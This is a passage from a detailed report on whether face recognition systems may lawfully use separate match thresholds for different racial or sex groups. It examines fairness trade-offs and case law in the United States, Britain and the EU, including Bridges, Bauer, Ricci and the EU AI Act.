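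Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, describe how to equalise both error rates and precision by changing the base rates. The institution first uses randomisation to equalise error rates. It then adjusts the penalties or rewards for each group until both groups behave alike, which makes their base rates equal and so their precision equal too. The drawback is that the same decision may carry a heavier penalty for one group than for another.

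This could make sense for fines that depend on income, but not for penalties that depend on race. It would also do little for a watchlist, because its base rates depend partly on whom the police choose to list. The police can change those rates directly by removing people who shouldn't be on the list.

### Which equality fits which use

The right choice depends mainly on who suffers from an error:

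| Use | Most serious common harm | What to equalise first |
|---|---|---|
| Live police watchlist | Police stop an innocent passer-by | False positive identification rate |
| Search of a police database | Someone in the database wrongly becomes a suspect | Each enrolled person's chance of being a false match |
| Unlocking a phone | A stranger gets in | False match rate |
| Passport gate | A genuine traveller is delayed | False non-match rate |
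| Evidence in court | The court gives a match too much weight | Strength of evidence that a given score represents |

A supporter of equal precision could object to the first row. If alerts are right half the time in one group and rarely in another, officers have a reason to take race into account when they respond, which calibration is meant to prevent. A minimum precision for every group would answer much of this serious objection. The impossibility theorems rule out certain combinations of equalities, but they don't rule out combinations of minimum standards. At the Metropolitan Police's reported false alert rate and a 90% hit rate, the two groups in the watchlist example have equal error rates, and both have a precision above 95%.

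If the system isn't accurate enough to meet such standards, someone has to decide which errors matter more. Penn and Patty compare this to asking a statistician whether a false positive is worse than a false negative. The answer depends on facts outside the statistics, such as whether an alert leads to a polite question or an arrest, and whether the person missed is a shoplifter or a murderer. Two police forces with the same algorithm and the same base rates could therefore reasonably choose different kinds of equality.

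## Whether group-specific thresholds are lawful in the United States

No US court appears to have ruled on a biometric threshold that depends on a person's race or sex, so lawyers have to reason from cases about hiring tests, university admissions and criminal sentencing. Under those cases, a threshold that depends on race is very hard to defend, though one that depends on sex has a better chance.

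US law recognises two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a trait such as race or sex, and a per-group threshold is an explicit case of this. Disparate impact means applying the same rule to everyone when it disadvantages one group without a good enough reason. A shared threshold could have a disparate impact if its error rates differ between groups.

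The U.S. Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), which concerned a power company that required diplomas and test scores for its better jobs. Congress later wrote the rule into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act (codified in Title 42 of the U.S. Code), the main federal law against job discrimination. A worker must first show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer must then prove that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business. The worker can also win by identifying an alternative practice that the employer refuses to adopt. Business necessity is no defence to intentional discrimination, so an employer can't justify a per-group threshold just by proving that it makes fewer mistakes.

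### The ban on race-norming

The clearest prohibition is section 106 of the Civil Rights Act of 1991. When employers select or refer candidates for jobs or promotions, it bars them from adjusting the scores of "employment related tests", or using different cut-offs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. (Age is not on the list.)

Congress was responding to a practice called race-norming. In the 1980s, many public employment offices gave jobseekers the General Aptitude Test Battery and converted each raw score into a percentile among test-takers of the same racial or ethnic group. Two people with the same raw score could therefore get different reported scores. The Departments of Labor and Justice disagreed about whether this was legal and fair, according to the National Academies' *Issues in Equity and Law*, and Section 106 settled the dispute.

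A per-group threshold works much like race-norming. In the toy example, the thresholds, 4 for group A and 4.5 for group B, are each set at the 99.997th percentile of that group's different-person scores. Section 106 has no exception for adjustments that make a test more accurate, which weakens a possible reply that race-norming changed who got referred for jobs, while these thresholds only make the evidence of identity equally strong.

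A face match is less clearly an employment-related test. Suppose an employer uses face recognition to check that the person taking an online hiring exam is the person who applied. Kim (2022), in *Race-Aware Algorithms*, suggests that section 106 might not cover a hiring algorithm that relies on existing data, such as a résumé, because the algorithm doesn't measure how someone performs an assigned task. A face match doesn't measure this either. But a failed match could end an application just as a failed exam would, so a cautious employer should assume that section 106 applies.

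Section 106 probably doesn't cover a face scanner at an office door, because the people using it already have jobs. But Title VII also bars discrimination in the "terms, conditions, or privileges of employment". With separate thresholds, an employee from group B who scores 4.2 can't get in, while a colleague from group A with the same score can. The harm may be small, but under *Muldrow v. City of St. Louis* (2024) a worker needs to show only some harm, not significant harm.

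The Supreme Court's 1978 *Manhart* decision would help an employee challenge a stricter face recognition threshold for their group. Los Angeles had required women to pay more into their pensions because women live longer on average. The generalisation was true, but the Court still found discrimination because each woman would have paid less if she had been a man. Similarly, an employee whose face resembles few others would still have to meet the stricter threshold because of their group.

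### Push-ups at the FBI

The closest precedent in favour of separate thresholds is the Fourth Circuit's *Bauer v. Lynch* (2016). Jay Bauer, a trainee FBI agent, did 29 push-ups on his last attempt at a fitness test that required 30 from men and 14 from women. A trial court applied *Manhart* and ruled for him. The Fourth Circuit vacated that ruling and held that an employer may set different fitness standards for men and women if they reflect physiological differences, place an equal burden on both sexes and require the same level of fitness.

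The FBI had tested 258 men and 64 women and set the push-up minimum for each sex one standard deviation below that sex's mean. About 84% of each sex could meet their minimum. These minimums have the same form as the thresholds μᵢ + τσᵢ in the group-specific normalisation described earlier, with τ = −1.

The FBI won when the case returned to the Eastern District of Virginia as *Bauer v. Sessions*. The judge noted that about 99% of both men and women had passed the test between 2004 and 2012. Bauer had objected that equal percentiles need not mean equal fitness, since the men in the original sample might have been among the fittest 1% of men and the women only among the fittest 20% of women. The judge replied that such an error would have shown up in later pass rates. But the rates would have stayed equal if later trainees came from the same unequal pools, so the reply doesn't fully answer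 the objection. Per-group thresholds have a similar weakness, because equal false match rates don't always mean equally strong evidence.

In *Gender-Normed Physical-Ability Tests Under Title VII*, Levin (2018) notes that the Fourth Circuit was the first federal appeals court to consider such tests directly. Bauer had also sued under section 106, which expressly bars different cut-offs by sex, but the court applied its equal-burden rule to that claim too. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

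An employer would have trouble relying on *Bauer* to justify separate face recognition thresholds. The decision binds federal courts only in Maryland, Virginia, West Virginia and the Carolinas, and it concerns sex, not race. It also depends on physical differences between men and women, which the FBI could not have removed by choosing a different push-up test. Gaps in false match rates vary enormously between algorithms, so an employer can often reduce them by buying a different algorithm.

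### Police and other government users

The Constitution's guarantee of equal protection applies to government agencies. If an agency classifies people by race, even with good intentions, courts apply strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling interest and narrowly tailored means. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act extends the same rule to private organisations that receive federal money.

*Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), which ended race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina, made strict scrutiny harder to pass. The Supreme Court said that, outside higher education, it had accepted only two compelling interests for using race: remedying specific, unlawful past discrimination, and preventing imminent danger in prisons, such as a race riot. The Court also objected that judges could not measure the universities' goals and that the universities'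 racial categories were "imprecise in many ways", which the Department of Justice (2025) has since quoted.

Suppose police use separate thresholds for a watchlist, and an innocent man from group A triggers an alert with a score of 4.2. He could sue because the same score would not have triggered an alert for a man from group B. The police could reply that their goal is to prevent wrongful stops, and that they can measure false match rates much more easily than a university can measure the benefits of diversity. A court might well accept that the goal is compelling.

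Narrow tailoring would be harder to show, because the police have several alternatives that don't classify people by race. They could raise the shared threshold, use normalisation without demographic labels or buy a better algorithm. A higher shared threshold would miss more wanted people, so the police could argue that it isn't an adequate substitute. They would struggle to make that argument about an algorithm that makes fewer errors of both kinds.

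The categories would also be a problem. The British test of the Police National Database algorithm showed that a threshold suited to Black women may not suit Black men. Finer categories would fit better, but the police would then have to sort people even more closely by race.

Police use race when they look for a suspect a witness has described, and Kim notes that courts generally don't apply strict scrutiny to this practice. But a per-group threshold differs from a witness's description of one suspect because it applies a generalisation about a racial group to every member.

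Courts review classifications by sex under intermediate scrutiny, which is less demanding than strict scrutiny. The government must show that the classification substantially advances an important goal and does not rest on stereotypes. In *United States v. Virginia* (1996), the Supreme Court required a military college to admit women, but accepted that the college would have to adjust its physical training for them. A measured difference in error rates is not a stereotype, so a court could uphold a threshold that depends on sex.

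*State v. Loomis* (2016) supports this view. Eric Loomis objected that the COMPAS software, which a Wisconsin court had consulted before sentencing him, took his sex into account. The state said the software did this only for statistical norming. Wisconsin's Supreme Court ruled against Loomis, reasoning that men and women reoffend at different rates and that using sex made the scores more accurate. But Loomis had raised a due process claim, not an equal protection claim, so the case is weak authority on how intermediate scrutiny would apply.

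Thresholds that depend only on sex would leave the gap between races, which is usually larger than the gap between sexes, and a special threshold for Black women would trigger strict scrutiny because it also depends on race. But courts require only a rational basis when a government classifies people by age, so an agency could probably set a stricter threshold for the elderly, who have more false matches than middle-aged people in NIST's tests.

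### Is it discrimination to correct a faulty measure?

Some scholars argue that a designer who uses race to correct an inaccurate measure isn't giving anyone preferential treatment. Hellman (2020) argues in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* that discrimination law is less of a barrier than many people assume, and that the mistaken belief that it bans every use of race makes algorithms less fair and less accurate.

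Kim gives an example from criminal justice. If unstable housing is a weaker sign of future crime among Black defendants than among white ones, a model that ignores race will overestimate the risk for Black defendants without stable housing. Letting the model use race would correct this error without systematically favouring either group. The same reasoning seems to apply to face recognition, since a score of 4 in the toy example is good evidence of a match in group A and no evidence in group B.

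Neither Hellman nor Kim says that per-group thresholds are clearly lawful. Hellman defends different "tracks", in which the algorithm uses race to decide how to weigh other information, but she distinguishes these from different thresholds. Kim thinks a model that applied race mechanically to reach a numerical goal would probably attract legal scrutiny. Setting a threshold for each racial group to equalize false match rates applies race in this way.

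The distinction between tracks and thresholds is also hard to maintain in face recognition. An operator could give each racial group its own normalisation formula, which looks like a track, and then apply a single threshold. As shown earlier, this can produce the same decisions as separate thresholds. If a court allowed one and banned the other, legality would depend on how the engineer wrote the formula, even when the decisions were identical.

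Kim also argues that rejected applicants may struggle to prove that race caused their rejection, because designers could have built many other reasonable models and no one knows which they would have chosen. This defence is plausible for a complex hiring model but much weaker for a face recognition system with two thresholds, because an expert can rerun the same photographs with a different racial label and see whether the result changes.

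Other scholars assume that using race this way is discrimination and look for a justification. Bent (2020), in *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal*, thinks an employer's best defence is that it is engaged in lawful affirmative action. Ho and Xiang (2020), in *Affirmative Algorithms*, propose that a government agency show that the correction makes up for the agency's own past discrimination. Kim doubts that agencies will volunteer evidence of their own discrimination. All these arguments predate the Harvard decision, which has made it even harder to use affirmative action as a justification.

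### Raising the shared threshold, retraining and normalising

Remedies that treat everyone alike are much safer, but under *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) a neutral rule isn't always enough. New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because nearly all those in line for promotion were white. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, even though the city had discarded everyone's results. To do so lawfully, the city needed "a strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. The Court reasoned that if section 106 bars an employer from rescoring a test by race, the employer normally can't take the larger step of discarding the test for racial reasons.

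A critic might cite *Ricci* to object if an operator raised a shared threshold because Black women had too many false matches. Kim reads *Ricci* more narrowly, as protecting candidates who had already studied for and taken an exam. The Court itself said that an employer may consider race when designing a fair test, before using it. On this reading, an operator may choose a strict threshold before it installs the system, or raise it later for future users. It could also adopt a race-neutral rule that no group's false match rate may exceed a certain level.

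People who have more misses at the strict threshold could claim disparate impact, but the gap would usually be small. With a shared threshold of 4.5 in the toy example, 99.4% of genuine attempts succeed in group A and 99.9% in group B. A long-standing rule of thumb treats a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of disparate impact, and group A's rate is more than 99% of group B's. The difference might still be statistically significant at a large employer, so a large employer should give workers another way in when the scanner fails.

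An employer that wants separate thresholds would also struggle to justify them under *Ricci*. It would need strong evidence that treating people differently by race was the only way to avoid disparate-impact liability, and it could often avoid that liability by raising the shared threshold or switching to another algorithm.

Retraining seems the safest remedy legally. Kim argues that adding data from an underrepresented group doesn't classify anyone by race when the system makes a decision. The same seems true of Linghu and colleagues' method, which uses ethnic labels only in training. Kim is less sure about methods that automatically adjust a model until a racial gap disappears. These methods look more suspect when the goal is proportional outcomes than when it is to keep the system from mistaking one person for another.

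Normalisation without demographic labels is probably lawful too. FairCal, for example, changes scores according to clusters of similar faces, not "on the basis of race", though the clusters may partly stand in for race. In *Students for Fair Admissions*, the Court warned universities not to do indirectly what it had forbidden them to do directly. Hellman, however, argues in *Diversity by Facially Neutral Means* that a neutral policy designed to increase racial diversity is constitutional because it isn't intended to harm anyone. The Fourth Circuit upheld a race-neutral admissions policy with that goal at a Virginia high school in 2023, and the Supreme Court declined to review it. An operator would have an even stronger case if its records showed that it was trying to correct misleading scores for everyone.

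Collecting demographic labels to test these remedies should raise little legal concern. Kim notes that governments routinely collect racial data and that a court rejected a constitutional challenge to the racial questions in the US census.

### Federal enforcement in December 2026

The federal government has largely stopped enforcing rules against disparate impact. An executive order of 23 April 2025 made it US policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". According to Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program, the order told agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority and asked the attorney general to consider whether federal law overrides state rules on disparate impact.

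On 10 December 2025, the Department of Justice removed disparate impact from its Title VI rules for organisations it funds, which include many police forces. The Standing's *U.S. Department of Transportation rescinds disparate-impact civil rights enforcement standard* (2026) reports that the Department of Transportation did the same in June 2026 for states, cities and transit agencies.

The Justice Department's rescission of its disparate-impact rules may have only a modest practical effect. A 2001 Supreme Court decision had already barred individuals from suing under them, and the department described its own enforcement since then as "minimal and sporadic". It also kept a rule requiring recipients to have racial data available, because such data can help prove intentional discrimination. Pillsbury's *US DOJ Rescinds Disparate Impact Rule* notes that the attorney general's July 2025 guidance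 still recommended that recipients evaluate the racial impact of neutral criteria.

Workers can still bring disparate-impact claims under Title VII. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Eliminates Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI. What’s Next?* explains that the statute itself provides for these claims, so only Congress or the Supreme Court can eliminate them.

These changes leave little federal protection for someone whom police wrongly stop because a shared threshold produces more false matches in their racial group. Under the Constitution, they would have to prove that the police intended to discriminate. The Supreme Court held in *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979) that this means showing officials chose a policy at least partly because it would harm one group more, not merely that they knew it would. A force that knows about a racial gap and ignores it may therefore face less risk under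 federal discrimination law than one that corrects it with race-specific thresholds. This gives forces a perverse incentive to ignore the gap, but they can still address it with one of the safer remedies.

### State laws

Some states go further than federal law. Washington's 2020 law on government use of face recognition requires suppliers to let outsiders test their systems for unfair differences between groups. If a test reveals a material difference, the supplier must adopt a plan to reduce it within 90 days. Virginia lets police use only algorithms that have shown high accuracy and "minimal performance variations" by race, skin tone, ethnicity and sex in NIST's tests. Both laws pressure suppliers to improve their algorithms, but neither requires police to set separate thresholds.

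Two state laws that took effect in January 2026 treat disparate impact differently. Illinois bars employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against workers or applicants. Texas prohibits AI systems designed to discriminate unlawfully, but under its law, disparate impact alone is not enough to prove intent. An employer with offices in both states could therefore face a claim over a biased face scanner under the Illinois law but not the Texas one.

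Illinois also has the country's best-known biometric privacy law, which requires companies to get written consent before they collect a scan of someone's face. The law does not require equal error rates across groups, so a company could comply with it and still use a scanner that makes ten times as many false matches in one group as in another.

### What the Rite Aid order requires

The most detailed federal testing requirements come from the FTC's settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. The *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) bans the company from using face recognition on customers for five years. It also requires the company to set up a testing programme before using face recognition on customers after the ban, or any other biometric surveillance during it.

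Rite Aid would have to test the system before installing it and at least once a year afterwards, under conditions close to those in its stores and with the consent of the people tested. It would have to measure any statistically significant differences in error rates by race, ethnicity, sex, gender, age or disability, "alone or in combination". It would also have to record whether each alert was correct, and review its gallery every month to remove images linked to two or more errors.

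Under the order, Rite Aid would have to stop using the system if it created a risk of substantial harm or discrimination that the company couldn't promptly fix. But the order doesn't require equal error rates across groups or set a maximum gap between them. It lets the company choose a remedy and doesn't mention separate thresholds.

The focus on statistical significance is a weakness because a small test can miss a large gap. If one customer in 1,000 triggers a false alert, the rule of 30 requires about 30,000 searches from a single group. The duty to check every alert partly makes up for this, because the records would accumulate.

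The order binds only Rite Aid, which closed its last stores in 2025. Bloomberg Law's *FTC's Rite Aid Action Puts AI Facial Recognition Users on Notice* (2023) reported that FTC commissioner Alvaro Bedoya wanted other companies to treat it as "a baseline" for their own fairness programmes. But the order exempts systems that identify employees who have given express consent, so a company that followed it would not have to test a face scanner that lets consenting employees into its building.

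## Whether group-specific thresholds are lawful in Britain and the European Union

In Britain, a match threshold that depends on race or sex is probably unlawful for most uses, though one that depends on sex has a better chance of being lawful in the United States. The European Union bans most systems that infer a person's race from their face, which means many operators could not find out which race-based threshold to apply. No court in either place appears to have ruled on a per-group threshold, so this analysis again relies on cases about other subjects.

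### Direct discrimination in Britain

The Equality Act 2010 covers employers, shops and public bodies, including the police. Under the Act, direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic such as race, sex or age. Direct discrimination generally cannot be justified, unless it is based on age. An operator could therefore justify a stricter threshold for elderly people if it was a proportionate way to reduce false matches, but could not justify one for women or Black people in the same way.

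In the toy example, who can complain depends on what the system is for:

| Use | With a threshold of 4 for everyone | With 4 for group A and 4.5 for group B |
|---|---|---|
| Live watchlist | Innocent people in B have more false matches | Police stop an innocent man from A who scores 4.2, but not one from B |
| Police database | Innocent people in B become suspects more often | An innocent person from A becomes a suspect at 4.2, but one from B doesn't |
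| Passport gate | Genuine travellers in A have more misses | The gate rejects a genuine traveller from B who scores 4.2, but admits one from A |

The complaints in the last column are about direct discrimination. In other settings, British courts have rejected three arguments an operator might make in reply: that it meant well, that the statistics are sound, and that the two groups are equally well off overall.

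In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a council let people of state pension age swim free. That age was 60 for women and 65 for men, so a 61-year-old man had to pay while his wife, also 61, did not. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that this was direct discrimination, even though the council had only wanted to help pensioners.

The House of Lords ruled in 2004 against British immigration officers at Prague airport, who had questioned Roma travellers more sceptically than others. Roma were more likely to be planning to claim asylum in Britain, but the judges held that officers had to treat each traveller as an individual.

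An Islamic school in Birmingham argued that separating boys from girls burdened both sexes equally. The Court of Appeal rejected this argument in 2017 because the school denied each pupil contact with the other sex based on the pupil's own sex. By the same reasoning, equal false match rates for groups A and B would not help the police defend a claim by a man from A whom they stopped at 4.2.

The Act requires the two people compared to be in materially similar circumstances. The best reply is that these two men's circumstances may differ, because a score of 4.2 is stronger evidence of a match in group A than in group B. Separate thresholds are also meant to demand equal evidence from everyone, unlike the Prague officers, who demanded more from Roma. But the system can distinguish the strength of the two scores only by using each man's race, and a court may well refuse to count that difference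 as a separate circumstance.

Other ways of identifying the group don't avoid the problem, because the Act also covers people treated badly because someone wrongly thinks they belong to a group, or because of another person's race. A passer-by could therefore complain about a threshold chosen after a classifier put them in the wrong group, and possibly about one chosen by the race of the person on the watchlist.

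The Act has narrow exceptions. It lets ministers authorise immigration officials to distinguish between people by nationality or by ethnic or national origin, so a passport gate with thresholds based on nationality might be lawful. It also permits proportionate measures to safeguard national security. Neither exception would cover a camera used on a shopping street to find people wanted for ordinary crimes.

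### A shared threshold as indirect discrimination

A shared threshold can be indirect discrimination if it puts one group at a particular disadvantage and the operator can't show that it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. It is not direct discrimination, because the system applies the same threshold whatever a person's race.

A claimant does not have to explain why the algorithm makes more mistakes for their group. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), older and ethnic minority civil servants had lower pass rates in a promotion test, and nobody knew why. The Supreme Court held that statistics could be enough to establish the disadvantage.

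Catching offenders is a legitimate aim, so the main dispute would then be over proportionality. The police would have to prove that they could not have achieved that aim with less harm to the affected group. Their position on the Police National Database looks weak, because they reversed the 2024 threshold rise even though it had reduced the bias. To justify the reversal, they would need evidence that enough of the leads lost under the higher threshold were correct. The reversal will be harder to defend once police can use the replacement algorithm.

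People whom the system misses more often at a strict shared threshold could also claim indirect discrimination. The claim seems weak against the police, since a miss usually benefits the person missed. A passport-gate operator could probably justify the strict threshold if an officer quickly dealt with rejected travellers.

Someone in a police database may also never learn that a search wrongly returned their face, so they may never know they have a claim.

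### Positive action

The Act has an exception for positive action. If an organisation reasonably thinks that people in a group suffer a disadvantage connected with a protected characteristic, it may take proportionate steps to help them overcome or minimise that disadvantage. In 2020 the Supreme Court relied partly on this exception when it allowed a housing association to reserve homes for Orthodox Jews, although the policy directly discriminated against other applicants.

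The best defence for a per-group threshold on a watchlist is probably that it protects one group without making the other worse off. Suppose police start with a threshold of 4 for everyone and raise only group B's to 4.5. Innocent people in B are better protected from false matches, and nobody in A is worse off. An innocent man from A would still ask why the police didn't give him the same protection. The police would have to show that using 4.5 for everyone would let too many wanted people go. They would also have to explain why they could not buy an algorithm with a smaller gap between the groups.

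At a passport gate the defence is weaker still, because the stricter threshold gives genuine travellers in group B more misses.

### What *Bridges* requires

Public bodies are also subject to the public sector equality duty, which requires them to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality of opportunity. The duty does not authorise a police force to discriminate directly in order to help a group.

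The leading case on face recognition is *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police*. The force used NEC's software about 50 times between 2017 and 2019 and may have scanned around 500,000 faces, according to the Court of Appeal's *Press Summary* (2020). Ed Bridges, who had twice been near the cameras, challenged their use. The court rejected his argument that the interference with his privacy was disproportionate, but he won on three other grounds. The force's rules gave officers too much discretion over where to use the cameras and whom to put on a watchlist, its data protection assessment was deficient, and it had not made reasonable enquiries into whether the software was biased by race or sex.

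There was no clear evidence that the software was biased. In *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors* (2020), the Court of Appeal said that relying on this absence of evidence put "the cart before the horse", because the duty exists to stop public bodies from overlooking such information.

The force had reported 290 alerts, of which 82 were correct and 208 were false. About 98% of the people correctly matched were white, as were 98.5% of those falsely matched, and an officer concluded that he had seen no bias. The judges replied that nobody knew who had walked past without triggering an alert, because the system deleted their data. Comparing the groups' false-alert rates requires knowing the makeup of the crowd. If 95% of it was white, people from other groups had about 0.3 times the white rate of false alerts, but if 99.5% was white, they had about three times the white rate.

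Among the same alerts, 82% of those for women were wrong, compared with 66% of those for men. The force attributed some of the women's false alerts to two people on the watchlist whose faces matched many others. This difference is in precision, the share of alerts that were correct, and doesn't measure how often innocent women triggered alerts.

The judges also rejected the force's other arguments. Having officers check each alert did not fulfil the duty, partly because people make mistakes in identifying strangers. NEC's refusal to release details of its training data was understandable, but the police could not pass their own duty to a supplier. The duty applied even though the deployments were a trial.

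RTAU, a government unit that promotes responsible technology, wrote in *Public sector equality duty and bias in algorithms* (2020) that the ruling could have significant implications for public sector algorithms generally. Computer Weekly reports that the government has since argued that independent testing means forces now satisfy the equality duty. This is reasonable for a force that uses the tested software at the tested setting. But the Court of Appeal also held that the duty is continuing, so a force should consider the new error rates before lowering its threshold.

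The duty concerns how a public body makes a decision, not what it decides. A force that has rigorously considered the effect on equality can choose how much weight to give that effect. Police chiefs might therefore have met the duty when they restored the lower database threshold in 2024, if they had properly considered the bias they knew about. They could still lose an indirect discrimination claim, because a judge would then examine the result of the decision.

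### The challenge by Thompson and Carlo

In April 2026 the High Court dismissed a challenge to the Metropolitan Police's policy on live face recognition. The claimants were Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, and Shaun Thompson, the anti-knife-crime activist whom the cameras wrongly identified near London Bridge. According to the court's *Press Summary* (2026), the software had matched Thompson to a photograph of his brother, who was on the watchlist. Even a fair algorithm can give a close relative a high score, so his case is weak evidence of a racial gap.

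The claimants argued that the policy, adopted in September 2024, left officers too much discretion over where to use the cameras and whom to look for. The court disagreed. The policy allows cameras only at crime or missing-person hotspots, in protective security operations such as those for major events, or where specific intelligence suggests that a wanted person will appear. It also sets criteria for watchlists and requires senior officers to authorise each deployment.

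The ruling does not settle whether the police's threshold is lawful. The claimants did not rely on the equality duty or argue that the policy was disproportionate. The judges accepted that a policy authorising discriminatory decisions could be unlawful, but the arguments they heard did not persuade them that this one was. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, also concludes that the narrow challenge left significant questions unanswered.

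Oswald, Jorgensen and colleagues, academics who study probabilistic systems in criminal justice, point out that nobody challenged the National Physical Laboratory's methods or conclusions either. They want tests under real conditions and ask who will check that thresholds remain appropriate in use. They report watchlists of 10,000 to 17,000 people. The laboratory's test at a threshold of 0.6 implies a false match rate that would produce about one false alert for every 3,500 people scanned against a watchlist of 17,000.

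The police paid Thompson a settlement, and Big Brother Watch's *Facial recognition fight* says the group supports him in seeking to appeal.

### Could human rights law require separate thresholds?

One human rights argument would favour separate thresholds. In *Thlimmenos v Greece*, the European Court of Human Rights held that a state can discriminate by failing to treat people differently when their situations are "significantly different", as Doughty Street Chambers' *Delimiting Thlimmenos discrimination* explains. Group B could argue that the same similarity score means something different for its members, so the police should make an exception to the shared threshold. The police would have to justify not making a different rule, according to the test summarised in the New Law Journal's *Discrimination* (2013).

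The Inner Temple Library note *Thlimmenos and positive discrimination* (April 2026) reports that the High Court has limited this principle to people who want an exception from a general rule that applies to them. Group B would meet that condition. But the European Court held in *Timishev v Russia* (2005) that a state cannot justify a difference in treatment based exclusively or decisively on ethnic origin. The police could avoid this conflict by raising the shared threshold, which would help group B without treating anyone differently by race.

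### The regulator and the promised law

The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, responded to the Police National Database findings by asking the Home Office for urgent clarity. It does not appear to have ordered police to change the threshold. In its February 2026 *Information Commissioner's response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework*, the ICO told the government that data protection law "must remain central" to the rules for biometric technologies. It supported police use of face recognition if that use is lawful, proportionate, transparent and subject to effective safeguards.

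The Home Office published the government's plans in *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* on 4 November 2026. A new statutory framework would cover police and other public bodies, and the promised watchdog would take over and expand the work of existing regulators. The Home Office also promised a statutory code of practice and independent tests for bias by age, gender and race. Its announcement set no maximum gap between groups and no minimum threshold.

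This framework is not yet law. It is due to be part of a Police Reform Bill, which the government had not introduced when William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, commented on the plans on 17 November. In *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), Webster welcomed the plans but asked how national technical standards would emerge and who would decide whether a particular technology was acceptable. He had seen differences in practice between forces that use live cameras. The answers to his questions will determine whether each force can still choose its own threshold.

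Parliament's Home Affairs Committee began an investigation into police technology on 25 November, and its *New inquiry* (2026) noted concerns about bias in face recognition.

### Using ethnicity data for tests and for live decisions

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the version Britain kept give special protection to data that reveal racial or ethnic origin and to biometric data used to identify someone. An organisation may process such data only under specific exceptions, such as explicit consent or a substantial public interest set out in law. A face recognition system with a separate threshold for each ethnic group would need an exception for the face template and another for the ethnic label. Sex and age do not have this special protection, so labels for them would not need an exception.

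Police work falls under separate rules, which allow the use of sensitive data only when strictly necessary. In the EU, these rules also prohibit profiling that leads to discrimination based on such data.

A tester can usually meet the GDPR's conditions more easily than an operator who wants to choose thresholds for live use, because passers-by on a street have not consented. The National Physical Laboratory's test subjects were volunteers, and a company can likewise ask volunteers for explicit consent to record their ethnicity, then delete the labels when it has finished.

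An exception in Britain's Data Protection Act 2018 lets organisations use ethnicity data to review equality of opportunity or treatment between groups, but not to make decisions about a particular person. An employer could therefore use this exception to measure its scanner's error rates by ethnic group, but not to look up an employee's ethnicity each time they arrive. It would need another legal basis for the lookup, and would still face the claim of direct discrimination.

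### The EU's AI Act

Since February 2025, the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has banned systems that infer a person's race, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation from biometric data. The ban would seem to cover a camera that inferred each passer-by's race to choose a threshold.

An exception covers categorisation that is ancillary to another commercial service and strictly necessary for objective technical reasons. An operator would find it hard to show strict necessity if it could raise the shared threshold or use normalisation without demographic labels. Police may have more freedom because the ban does not cover some categorisation of biometric data in law enforcement, though the scope of this exception is unclear.

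The ban also doesn't cover labelling lawfully acquired datasets, so a developer may use software to sort test photographs by apparent ethnicity, even if it isn't allowed to run the same software on people at a shop entrance. The ban doesn't cover group labels taken from official records, or software that infers only sex or age, either.

The Act also bans police from using live remote identification in public places. The exceptions include searches for missing people and certain victims, specific threats to life, and suspects in listed serious crimes. National law must allow the use, and a court or independent authority must normally approve it in advance. British police aren't subject to the Act and use live cameras to look for a much wider range of people. Police in the EU therefore have to choose a threshold for a live watchlist less often.

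Most of the Act's other rules on face recognition concern "high-risk" systems, which include remote identification but not one-to-one verification of a claimed identity. These rules were due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them until 2 December 2027. Developers will then have to check their data for biases that could lead to discrimination, achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and document how accurate the system is for the specific groups it is meant to cover. Two people will normally have to verify a match before anyone acts on it. None of these rules requires equal error rates across groups. As of December 2026 the bans apply, but a buyer who wants error rates by group must require them in the contract.

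The Act's original text also lets developers of high-risk systems use sensitive data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, if synthetic or anonymous data are not enough. They must restrict access to the data and delete them once they have corrected the bias. The European Commission's postponement proposal would also have moved this permission to a part of the Act that applies sooner and extended it to other AI systems.

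A developer might argue that a per-group threshold is a way of correcting bias. The permission could perhaps cover calculating the thresholds from a labelled test set. It fits using the thresholds much less well, because the system would need a group label for every person it compared, and the operator couldn't delete those labels while the system still used them to choose thresholds.

### Sex-based insurance prices

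The nearest EU case on group-specific rules is *Test-Achats* (2011). A 2004 directive required insurers to charge men and women the same, but let countries make exemptions if accurate statistics showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. For example, young women often paid less for car insurance because they had fewer serious accidents. The Court of Justice ruled the exemption invalid from 21 December 2012, and Britain amended the Equality Act to comply.

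An opponent of per-group thresholds can argue that they, like the sex-based pension contributions in the US case *Manhart*, judge individuals by an accurate average for their group. The case for a ban seems even stronger for race, because the EU's racial equality directive never had an exemption like the one that let insurers charge men and women different premiums.

The comparison is imperfect because the court's reasoning was fairly narrow. The directive had set equal prices as its goal and treated men and women as comparable, so the court objected to an exemption that could last indefinitely. It did not hold that every rule based on sex is unlawful. A temporary per-group threshold, used until a better algorithm is available, would be less open to this objection.

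The insurers were also measuring a real difference in accident rates, whereas a per-group threshold corrects for an algorithm that gives some groups misleading scores. This makes the threshold easier to defend morally, but it also means the operator has an alternative, because a developer can fix the algorithm, while an insurer can't change who has accidents.

Equal insurance prices mostly moved costs from one sex to the other, whereas a strict shared threshold protects everyone from false matches but causes more misses. A court that weighed these effects could decide differently from the court in *Test-Achats*, although the direct discrimination rules for race give it little discretion to do so.

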